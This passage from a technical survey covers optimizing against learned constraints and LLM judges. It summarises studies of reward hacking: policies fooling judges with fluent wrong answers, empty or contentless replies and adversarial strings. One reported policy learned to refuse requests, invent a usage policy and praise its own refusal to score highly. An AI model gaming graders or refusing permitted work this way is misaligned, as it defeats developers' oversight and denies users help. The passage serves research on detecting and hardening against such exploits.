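Now let the cost be $\beta u - v$. A larger $v$ always lowers this cost, so the optimizer goes to the edge, $v = 0.1$. If $\beta$ is positive, it picks $u = 0$, and the decision is feasible because the sum is 0.1. If $\beta$ is negative, it picks $u = 1$, and the sum of 1.1 violates the true constraint. The selected risk is the share of costs with a negative $\beta$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Raising the coverage target to 99% moves the bad corner from $(1, 0.1)$ to about $(1, 0.01)$, which is still infeasible.

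This gate looks good on random inputs. The accepted strip covers a tenth of the square and only a twentieth of the strip is infeasible, so the precision of acceptance is 95%. The result also does not depend on the model being too lenient everywhere. The same argument holds for $v - \tfrac{1}{2}$, the least-squares fit to $h$ that uses $v$ alone, which errs equally in both directions.

### Coverage where the optimizer lands

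The square is an artificial worst case, but simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the Hanoi water network gave similar results. Without a margin, 48.8%, 36.6% and 50.7% of the returned decisions violated the true constraint. With a margin that covered 89 to 94% of random inputs, 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5% did. In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin slightly increased violations.

Thind and colleagues measured coverage directly in a separate experiment on the reactor and the plant. The margin covered at least 89.5% of random inputs in all 30 runs, but at the returned decisions coverage fell below 90% in 26 runs and was 17% in the worst. To find out whether the model was weak near the edge in general, they also tested random points as close to the edge as the returned decisions. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher at these random points than at the returned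 decisions. They then added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a safe point. As they strengthened it, coverage at the returned decisions rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. Most of the loss therefore came from which points near the edge the optimizer selected in pursuing the objective.

On the reactor, raising the coverage target from 90% to 99% widened the margin. One type of model then covered all its returned decisions, but their objective values were 20 to 26% worse. A neural network still fell 3 to 23 points short.

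Ovalle and colleagues had reported much better results. In their tests, which included the same reactor, their method met its 90% target over 100 optimization problems. It uses a margin that widens where a second model expects larger errors. In the later experiments, the 17% figure came from a margin of this kind on that reactor. The two studies fitted their models differently, which may explain the gap. Ovalle and colleagues also prove that a returned decision is feasible with at least the target probability. The proof assumes that, among truly feasible points, whether a point passes the learned constraint is independent of whether the margin covers it. They concede that this could fail if the accepted region contains disproportionately many inputs with poor coverage. Coverage on random inputs cannot confirm the assumption, because it concerns how the optimizer changes the sample.

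### Calibrating on returned decisions

The remedy in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* is to test the constraint on the decisions the optimizer returns. The engineer draws a set of costs, runs the optimizer on each with several candidate margins, and simulates the returned designs to check which are feasible. The engineer then fixes the chosen margin and repeats the test on 300 new costs, because the margin may have done well on the first set partly by luck.

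The main study set a target of at most 12% for the selected risk and certified a margin if it produced no more than 19 violations in 300. A margin with a true risk of 12% would produce 36 on average, and the chance of it producing 19 or fewer is below 1 in 800. Since the study tested 40 margins, the probability that it certified any margin exceeding the target is at most 5%. This holds for any learned model and any optimizer if nothing changes after certification and future costs come from the same distribution. If the distribution differs, the bound on the risk rises by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

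On fresh costs, none of the 22 certified margins that the researchers retested had a violation rate above 5%, while the 8 rejected margins had rates of 13 to 20%.

A further experiment compared ways of shaping the margin at equal cost, without the certificate. The new method fits a correction mainly to errors at returned decisions and at points near the edge. It had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. Part of the advantage came from the extra training points. On the reactor, at the largest cost budget, the new correction had a violation rate of 7%, against 33% for the margin of Ovalle and colleagues and 12% for a version of their margin retrained on the same points. Retraining barely helped on the water network, where the new correction had a rate of 10%, against 44% for the original margin and 43% for the retrained one. At the smallest budget, the new correction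 still failed 42% of the time on the reactor, a rate at which the full procedure would not have issued a certificate.

All this requires access to the truth. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulations.

### When errors cause excess caution

Errors in a constraint do not always lead to violations. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples possible movements and filters them through a list of constraints, most important first. If no sample passes a constraint, the planner returns to the samples it had before applying that constraint and keeps those that violate it least. If some samples pass every constraint, it keeps those that satisfy the last one by the widest margin. It then draws the next batch of samples around the ones it kept.

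In one test, the planner had to steer around a forbidden disk to a goal. With exact distances to the disk and the workspace boundary, it arrived safely. When the researchers added random noise to the distances, or used a constraint model trained on only half of the workspace, the planner stopped well short of the goal and stayed clear of the disk. It broke the constraints in three of five runs when the distances were exact but its model of its own motion had an 80% speed error.

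The selection rule may be part of the reason. Minimising an objective pushes decisions towards the edge of the accepted region, where the optimiser can exploit a constraint that is too lenient, while preferring a larger margin pushes them away from it. False alarms can still block the route. The evidence is thin, with five runs per condition in a toy environment, and a harder task in the same paper gave the opposite result. In that task, the planner had to push a block to a goal, with obstacle avoidance ranked just below progress. When learned predictions replaced exact ones for both the motion and the constraints, the share of time spent violating the obstacle constraint rose from 0.5% to 10.4%.

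### From engineering designs to text

None of these experiments used an LLM judge or text. The arithmetic of selection carries over, though, as an invented example shows. Take the judge from the earlier calculations. Of all candidate answers, 27% are correct and accepted, and 7% are wrong and accepted. Now let the system submit the accepted answer that scores highest on a second objective, such as apparent helpfulness. Suppose that the top band of this objective contains 5% of the accepted correct answers and 20% of the accepted wrong ones. Among accepted answers in the top band, the share of correct ones is

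$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.05}{0.27 \times 0.05 + 0.07 \times 0.20} = 0.49$$

If the objective does not separate answers within or below the top band, the success rate is 63% with 4 candidates, 70% with 16 and 51% with 100. Picking at random among the accepted answers gives 64%, 79% and 79% for the same numbers of candidates. The judge and its error rates are the same throughout.

Selecting on the second objective can also raise the share of correct answers. If the top band held 20% of the accepted correct answers and 5% of the accepted wrong ones, heavy selection would pick a correct answer 94% of the time. The effect depends on whether the judge's false acceptances score better or worse on the second objective than its true ones. A developer can estimate this by checking a sample of the accepted answers that score highest on the second objective, but cannot learn it from the judge's accuracy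 on ordinary answers.

Something close to the bad case has happened with code. In *KernelClaw* (2026), language-model agents rewrite GPU programs to make them faster, and each program must pass a finite set of correctness tests. The average speedups on two sets of 100 tasks were 6.98 and 7.89 times. The developers then read every program with a speedup above ten and found one in each set that passed the tests without doing the full computation. When they replaced those two programs with the fastest valid ones, the averages fell to 3.47 and 3.92. In each set, one wrongly accepted program had supplied about half of the average, which implies that its apparent speedup was more than 350 times.

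An implausible result on the second objective can be a warning sign. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, calculate the fastest the hardware could do the work and flag any program that beats this limit by more than 10%. Helpfulness has no such physical limit, so this check has no obvious equivalent for most text.

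The certificate of Thind and colleagues could in principle cover a search that includes a judge. A developer would run the whole search on a few hundred prompts and have experts check the answers it returned. But the search has to stay fixed afterwards, and during training every update changes the policy. The check must also be trustworthy, and a second judge may share the first one's errors. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) addresses LLM judges more directly, with a statistical guarantee on the share of verdicts that are wrong when the judge does not abstain. That guarantee applies to outputs like those in the calibration data, so it would need new calibration data once an optimizer started choosing the outputs.

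Language models do have one advantage over the engineering solvers. A standard correction for a change of distribution reweights each calibration example by how much more likely it has become. It fails for a solver that returns points on the edge, because random inputs land exactly there with probability zero. A language model gives every answer a probability that developers can compute before and after training. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use these probabilities to limit how far an optimized policy $\pi_t$ may move from a safe one $\pi_0$:

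$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(y \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

A small $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the safe one, and a large $\beta$ leaves the optimized policy almost unchanged. If no answer may become more than three times as likely as under the safe policy, violations that made up 2% of the safe policy's answers can make up at most 6% of the new policy's. The method itself estimates the risk from the safe policy's record, starting from the safest setting and loosening the limit only while the estimated risk stays within the target. This avoids the bias of estimating the risk of many policies and then deploying the least restricted one that looks safe, which favours policies whose risk happens to be underestimated.

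They tested the method on a language model with 14 million parameters that proposed sequences for a synthetic design problem. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The limit controlled the violation rate, and moderate settings gave slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. The guarantee covers the average violation rate, so it resembles an expected-cost constraint more than a gate. It also requires true outcomes for the calibration data. If an LLM judge's verdicts replaced those outcomes, the guarantee would limit how often the judge rejects answers, and bad answers that the judge wrongly accepts would not count as violations.

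## Training against a judge as the reward

When the judge's approval is the whole reward, training can raise that approval for hundreds of steps while the policy gets no better at its task. Wang measured this on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, using two Qwen policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. Wang formed 12 policy–judge pairs and ran GRPO on each two to four times, for 150 to 250 steps per run, without a KL penalty.

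The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was

$$r = \sigma(aG + b), \qquad G = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

where $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$ are the judge's internal scores for its two possible replies and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wang fitted $a$ and $b$ on answers written before this training began, so that $r$, a graded score, approximated the probability that an answer was correct.

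The results for half of the pairs show the range:

| Judge | Policy | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 | Wrong training answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.5B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 78% |
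| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 54% |

Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairs. It stayed flat under the strongest of the eight judges, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and ended 2 to 31 points lower than it began under the others. At a fixed threshold that passed 80% of correct answers before training, the false positive rate late in training was 0.47 to 0.54 under the strongest judge and 0.76 to 0.99 under the rest. A gate at that threshold would therefore have passed about half or more of the wrong answers these policies had learned to write, although no policy trained on the pass/fail verdict itself.

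The training curves would have looked encouraging, because the share of correct answers during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 51% to 74%. But training samples answers at random from the policy, while the held-out test used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step. Wang compared the two after 50 steps in four of these pairs. In the pair that rose from 51% to 74%, accuracy on random samples had risen by 23 points and greedy accuracy by 3.5, which is within the margin of error. The policy was mostly giving its usual answers more consistently. This also happened early in training when the reward was based on the true answer, so it isn't a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge, though it can hide such exploitation.

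A control experiment used the same recipe with the true answer as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points of greedy accuracy on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is only weak evidence against that judge. Its collapse to 2% or 9% under the weakest judges can be attributed to them, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% with true answers as the reward.

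The exploits were ordinary wrong answers. Of 220 that fooled a judge, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Almost all were fluent, confident solutions, and in nearly every pair they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected, so neither a length limit nor a scan for odd symbols would have caught them.

### Judge quality, or the gap between judge and policy

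One account of judge exploitation holds that it depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Another holds that the judge's own quality decides it. To compare them, Wang measured how deeply each policy fooled its judge by the share of the remaining room that its false positive rate used up:

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

Here $f_0$ is the false positive rate before training and $f$ is the rate late in training. Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 pairs, better judges were harder to fool (correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judge quality correlated more weakly with the gap, and the interval includes zero (−0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34).

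Twelve pairs are too few to separate the accounts, although the result appears to favor judge quality. The gap is $\text{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{accuracy})$, where accuracy is the policy's own and takes only two values in this study. Judge quality and the gap therefore rank judges of the same policy identically, and only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish them. The interval for the difference between the correlations just reaches zero. Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance are evidence against the gap. In one, the small policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a larger gap than the bigger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one, yet it reached $h = 0.5$ after about 26 steps instead of 90. The study barely tests the case that worries people most, a judge much weaker than the policy, because only one judge was smaller than its policy and it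 came from a different model family.

Across model families, a judge's size is a poor predictor of $h$. With the small policy, $h$ ended at 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge. All of these judges were tested on one kind of problem and answered in one word without reasoning first. These results therefore don't show whether a judge that reasons before scoring would do better.

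### Graded scores from judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies that question on open-ended instructions, which have no answer key. It uses the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a model with 120 billion parameters, as a substitute for ground truth. This model scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores. Policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these smaller judges. The reward was again graded. It was the judge's expected score $\sum_k k\,p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the probability the judge gives to score $k$.

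Judges that scored immediately failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the large model rose for a while and then fell. With bigger judges, the large model's scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall, and neither did giving the judge criteria that the large model had written for each instruction.

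Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The large model's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. But when the researchers read one such policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and add a note praising the refusal. Asked for an essay on habits worth changing, it refused to write any text. It did this consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. The judge used in training and the large model both gave these outputs high scores, even though the large model's instructions warned about this pattern. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the policy beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

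The training had succeeded by the study's own measure, and only reading the outputs showed otherwise. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem either. Two 4-billion-parameter versions of the judge agreed with the large model almost equally well (85.1 and 85.9 out of 100). Yet policies trained against the first soon began to score poorly with the large model, while those trained against the second scored well. Unlike the first, the second judge had been trained on the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores. A plausible explanation is that it picked up the large model's weaknesses, so an exploit found on one also worked on the other. If so, a held-out judge is a poor check when the judge used in training was trained on its outputs.

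The researchers also tried a judge that only picks the better of two answers, and the outcome was the same. Each verdict was binary, but the reward was an answer's win rate against the others in its group. That rule sets no threshold at which an answer is good enough, so the result is not evidence about gates.

With a real judge it is hard to know which of its many biases a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a bias of known origin. Its reward is

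$$R = J + \alpha\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $J$ is a graded rubric score from a judge with 27 billion parameters. The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a policy with 4 billion parameters exploited the bias in six of eight settings. The bonus is binary, but it adds to a score and blocks nothing.

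Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began early when the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so ordinary improvement did not select against it. The two latest cases both involved self-praise, which at the start was more common in bad answers. With six runs, this is only a correlation. Once a policy had found a bias, its ability to produce the feature limited how fast the feature spread. The policy could produce the fixed layout on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the layout spread most slowly. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost no difference to the speed of spread.

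The bonus for self-praise also hurt performance on the task itself. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

### Whether pass/fail verdicts protect the judge

One reason to expect binary verdicts to help is how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.98 and four others 0.99. GRPO scales their rewards to −1 and +1, the same as if the judge had failed the first four and passed the others. A graded score therefore keeps pushing the policy toward higher scores even when the remaining differences are meaningless. With a pass/fail verdict, all eight answers pass and the group has no effect. However, an answer the judge wrongly passes still earns the full reward.

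Wang, Liu and colleagues and CHERRL all used graded scores. Other experiments used a pass/fail verdict as the only reward. They can show whether a binary verdict protects a judge under optimization pressure, but not what a veto does when a separate objective is being optimized.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy learned to exploit its judge. Qwen2.5-72B, a judge with 72 billion parameters, compared each answer with a reference solution and returned yes or no. This was easier than the task Wang's judges had, because it required no problem solving. The policy's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), until they contained little more than phrases that announce a solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

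The team then tested a dozen judges on ten answers without content, such as a blank, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of them and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 81%. GPT-4o accepted 15%, Claude 4 12% and o1 6%, though Claude 4 accepted 58% for its worst combination of answer and question set. Qwen2.5-72B judged 94% of answers correctly on a benchmark of ordinary answers, so a developer who measured only that would have considered it an excellent gate.

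In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for short, natural-looking strings that turn a judge's "No" into a "Yes". They tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string from the pool worked on more than 90% of the questions when it replaced the whole answer. This is a worst case, since a pool could hold hundreds of strings and the median string worked on 30%. When they added the strings to an actual wrong solution, the average success rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, 28% for a small Llama judge and 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialised grader.

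To test whether a policy finds such weaknesses by itself, Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on binary verdicts from Qwen3-30B, without showing the policy any of the strings. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 outputs. This happened in 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. Empty answers made up 88% of the false acceptances. On the competition problems, only 52.5% of all accepted outputs were correct. A 7-billion-parameter policy did less harm because it solved more problems. The judge wrongly accepted 96 to 191 of its outputs per run, and 85% of its accepted outputs were correct.

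These non-answers look very different from the fluent mistakes in Wang's study, probably because the judge has a reference solution and not because its verdict is binary. The judge can check that 31 is not 41, so a persuasive wrong sum no longer passes. Only answers that the judge fails to treat as answers at all still get through.

### Which weakness training finds first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses that no policy ever uses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy already produces and the judge already accepts. They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of times per training step that both happen:

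$$E = N\,\hat p\,f$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat p$ is the share of those answers that show the pattern before training, and $f$ is the rate at which the judge accepts the pattern. If the policy did not change, $T$ steps would yield $T \cdot E$ rewarded exploits. In practice the number grows faster, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

The judges gave binary verdicts and saw a reference answer, and $N$ was 256. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced contentless answers spontaneously. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would give an exposure below 0.03 rewarded exploits per step, or fewer than nine in a run of 300 steps. The patterns that became established in the main runs had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. This explains how a judge can fail a static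 test badly and still get through a training run without the policy learning to exploit it.

Lyu and colleagues could study exploitation only by planting the patterns in the policy's earlier fine-tuning data, at rates from 0.3% to 4% each. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs against seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. They also ran a test with just two planted patterns. In four of these runs, the policy produced one pattern about four to six times as often as the other, though the judge accepted it less often (61% against 90% in one case, 69% against 86% in another). The policy exploited the more common pattern each time, as the product of exposure and acceptance rate predicts.

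All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy could solve once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to these problems early in training, so an accepted exploit was rare in its group and received a scaled reward of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted about two thirds of the answers to easy problems, where the same exploit received 0.7 to 0.8. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources. A strict gate on a difficult task should produce the same conditions, because each false pass moves the policy more when fewer answers pass.

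When the researchers added a rule rejecting the winning pattern, another pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before. This is close to what Arbital's article on unblocked strategies predicted. High acceptance rates also matter more as training goes on. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group, so once one exploit fills the group, only one with a higher acceptance rate can displace it. This happened in several runs, so exposure predicts which exploit appears first but not which one dominates at the end.

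The numbers do not carry over to other set-ups. In a batch larger than 256, each rewarded answer has a smaller effect on the update, so more rewarded answers may be needed for the same effect. The method also covers only patterns that someone has already listed, and the fluent errors in Wang's runs would not be on such a list. Exposure in those runs is high from the start, because a policy that is wrong two thirds of the time, with a judge that accepts a quarter of its errors, is rewarded for a mistake on about one answer in six.

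### The case for stronger or hardened judges

The evidence partly supports the view that these failures come from poor judges, and that a capable judge, or one trained to resist, would avoid them. In each of three model families, Wang's larger judge was fooled less deeply than the smaller one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a recent Qwen judge with 27 billion parameters accepted only two of the 14 patterns, each on at most 1.5% of the problems, so the researchers did not train against it. But a newer judge can still be highly vulnerable to a single pattern. A sister model with 35 billion parameters accepted one symbol on 85% of the problems and almost none of the other patterns.

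Larger judges have not been reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the best balance of accuracy and resistance at 7 to 14 billion, with more false acceptances again at 32 and 72 billion. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average false acceptance rate of the 72-billion-parameter judge from 67% to 51%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter judge from 13% to 40%. Hiding the question and showing only the answer and the reference was simpler and worked better on mathematics, cutting the largest judge's rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions, which a judge often needs to see, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

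Targeted training has produced the strongest results. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the contentless answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. None of the test phrases appeared in its training data.

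Li and colleagues hardened a Qwen3-30B judge by fine-tuning it on the strings it had wrongly accepted, then used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. None of the 10 runs on competition mathematics or the 10 on GSM8K collapsed. On the competition problems, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and precision rose from 52.5% to 88%. The judge also began rejecting almost all empty answers, an exploit the policy had found on its own. However, the runs were short, the policy was small, and the gain in accuracy (from 15.4% to 19.0%) was measured with a rough automatic check.

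The same paper shows that a judge can resist attacks in static tests and still fail as a reward. A specialised grader called General-Verifier accepted fewer than 4% of the wrong answers under the entire pool of strings, far better than the general-purpose judges. When it was used as the reward, all five runs collapsed. The policy learned to stop before giving an answer, and the grader made up the missing answer and approved it.

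Judges also do well when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward was a judge's binary verdict, made without a reference answer. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They tried four sets of judging instructions. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong answers approved. With the most explicit set, the policy's training closely followed that of a policy rewarded by an exact program, and both gained about 20%. In a separate experiment on integrals, the policy improved even though the judge accepted roughly 10% of bad solutions.

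Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge a policy that was better than it at the task. The policy's score on a university integration contest rose from 50% to 67%, while GPT-4o itself scored 42%. The contest has only 20 problems, and integrals are far easier to check by differentiation than to find, but the result suggests that a judge does not have to be better than its policy at the task.

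*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, to grade answers to short factual questions. The judge again gave binary verdicts using a reference answer. Human graders checked 100 of its verdicts before training and 100 after, and found no false acceptances in either set. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a false acceptance rate of about 3%, or higher if many of the answers were correct. That the same model worked as a reward here but failed in the other project fits the exposure argument that a weakness does no harm as long as the policy does not produce the answers that trigger it.

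All of that judge's errors were false rejections. Training can spread such errors, even though they only withhold credit. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only, but when the judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the error spread to new questions of that kind. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates.

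## Constrained reinforcement learning with learned costs and judges

Developers can train a model to be helpful while limiting its average harm score, instead of making a judge's approval the whole reward. Most methods enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty, so the harm score is still part of the reward.

### How a limit becomes a penalty

Under an expected-cost constraint, the optimizer maximises the average reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ while keeping the average cost $\mathbb{E}[C]$ at or below a limit $d$. $R(x,y)$ is the reward for helpfulness, and $C(x,y)$ is the cost that a learned model or judge assigns for harm.

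Ordinary policy training can raise an average but has no direct way to enforce a limit. Optimizers therefore combine the two averages into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The policy is trained to maximize $L$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is adjusted to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ arbitrarily low. If the policy complies, the lowest value of $L$ over $\lambda$ is $\mathbb{E}[R]$. The policy with the highest $L$ under its worst-case $\lambda$ is therefore the most helpful one that complies.

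In practice, training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score each answer for reward and cost.
2. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the optimizer updates the policy to raise the average of $R - \lambda C$. (The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every answer, so it has no effect.)
3. The optimizer compares the batch's average cost $\bar C$ with the limit and sets $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar C - d))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

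In the fever example, suppose the cost is pass/fail and the limit is 5%. The balanced answer has a helpfulness reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0. The detailed answer has a reward of 1.00 but fails the safety check, so its net reward is $1 - \lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.10, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the policy gives the detailed answer 45% of the time. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises to 0.14, but the detailed answer still has a net reward of 0.86, so the policy gives it even more often. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.20, the balanced answer has the higher net reward and the policy shifts back toward it. The multiplier keeps rising until fewer than 5% of answers fail, then falls, and the cycle can begin again. At exactly 0.20, both answers have a net reward of 0.80, so the reward doesn't favor giving the detailed answer 5% of the time over any other rate.

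For any fixed positive $\lambda$, the policy trains on a scalar reward, $R - \lambda C$, that includes the judge's verdict. If the cost is graded, every reduction in it earns more reward, even on an answer that is already safe. This pressure ends only when $\lambda$ reaches zero, which happens if a policy trained on helpfulness alone would stay within the limit. In the example it would not, because the unsafe answer is more helpful.

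Getting a detailed answer past the judge raises its reward by $\lambda = 0.20$ here. Under the gate $V \cdot H$, it raises the reward by 1.00, because a rejected answer gets zero reward. The gate therefore gives a policy that mostly writes unsafe answers a much stronger incentive to fool the judge. Under either arrangement, a policy that already gives the balanced answer would gain 0.20 by switching to a detailed one that fools the judge.

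The multiplier depends only on measured harm. If the judge accepts a share $f$ of harmful answers and never rejects a harmless one, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of $0.05/(1-f)$. One of Wang's mathematics judges went from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 86%. If the same happened to a safety judge with harmful answers, the 5% limit would go from allowing a true rate of about 7% to allowing 36%. As the policy learned to produce harmful answers that the judge accepts, the measured rate would fall, lowering the multiplier.

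### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this scheme to a language model trained on human feedback. It started with a gate, the condition that $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so the paper replaced the gate with a limit on the average cost.

Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model learned from the safety labels to give harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs, and learned from the harmlessness rankings how far from zero each cost should be.

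The training loop differed from the textbook version in a way that matters for the judge. It updated the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C - d)$$

A multiplier updated this way can become very small but never reaches zero, so the cost model always has some weight in the reward. The loop also divided the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the starting value in two of the three rounds, helpfulness and harm had equal weight.

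To test whether the moving multiplier helped, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven fixed weights $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Low weights improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and high weights did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the adaptive method did in GPT-4's comparisons of the answers. This is evidence for adjusting the weight during training but not for using a gate, since both methods combine the cost with the reward at every step.

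The main experiment ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B. Human evaluators flagged 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. Because humans assigned these labels, the improvement was more than a drop in the cost model's scores. However, the evaluators used the same harm categories as the training data, so they would probably miss harms that those categories leave out.

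The constraint was one of several protections against exploitation of the cost model. In each round, the researchers collected new labels on the current policy's answers and fitted a new cost model, and from the second round they also searched for prompts that provoked harmful answers. After the first round, they tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3. The result therefore shows that the whole procedure worked with a judge refitted every round. A developer who fitted one cost model and optimized against it for as long could get much worse results.

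### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Suppose a policy answers two prompts, one with a cost of −4 and the other with a cost of +2. The average cost is −1, which satisfies a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe. Because the average is below the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls, and the pressure to fix the second answer weakens. That answer's cost could rise to +4 without breaking the limit. As long as $\lambda$ is positive, lowering the first answer's cost from −4 to −6 is rewarded as much as lowering the second's from +2 to 0, even though only the second change makes an unsafe answer safe.

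Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem safety compensation. It resembles the compensation between criteria in a weighted sum, except that here a very safe answer makes up for an unsafe one. It requires a graded cost. A pass/fail cost can't fall below zero, and its average is the share of answers that fail.

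Their remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$C^{+} = \max(C, 0)$$

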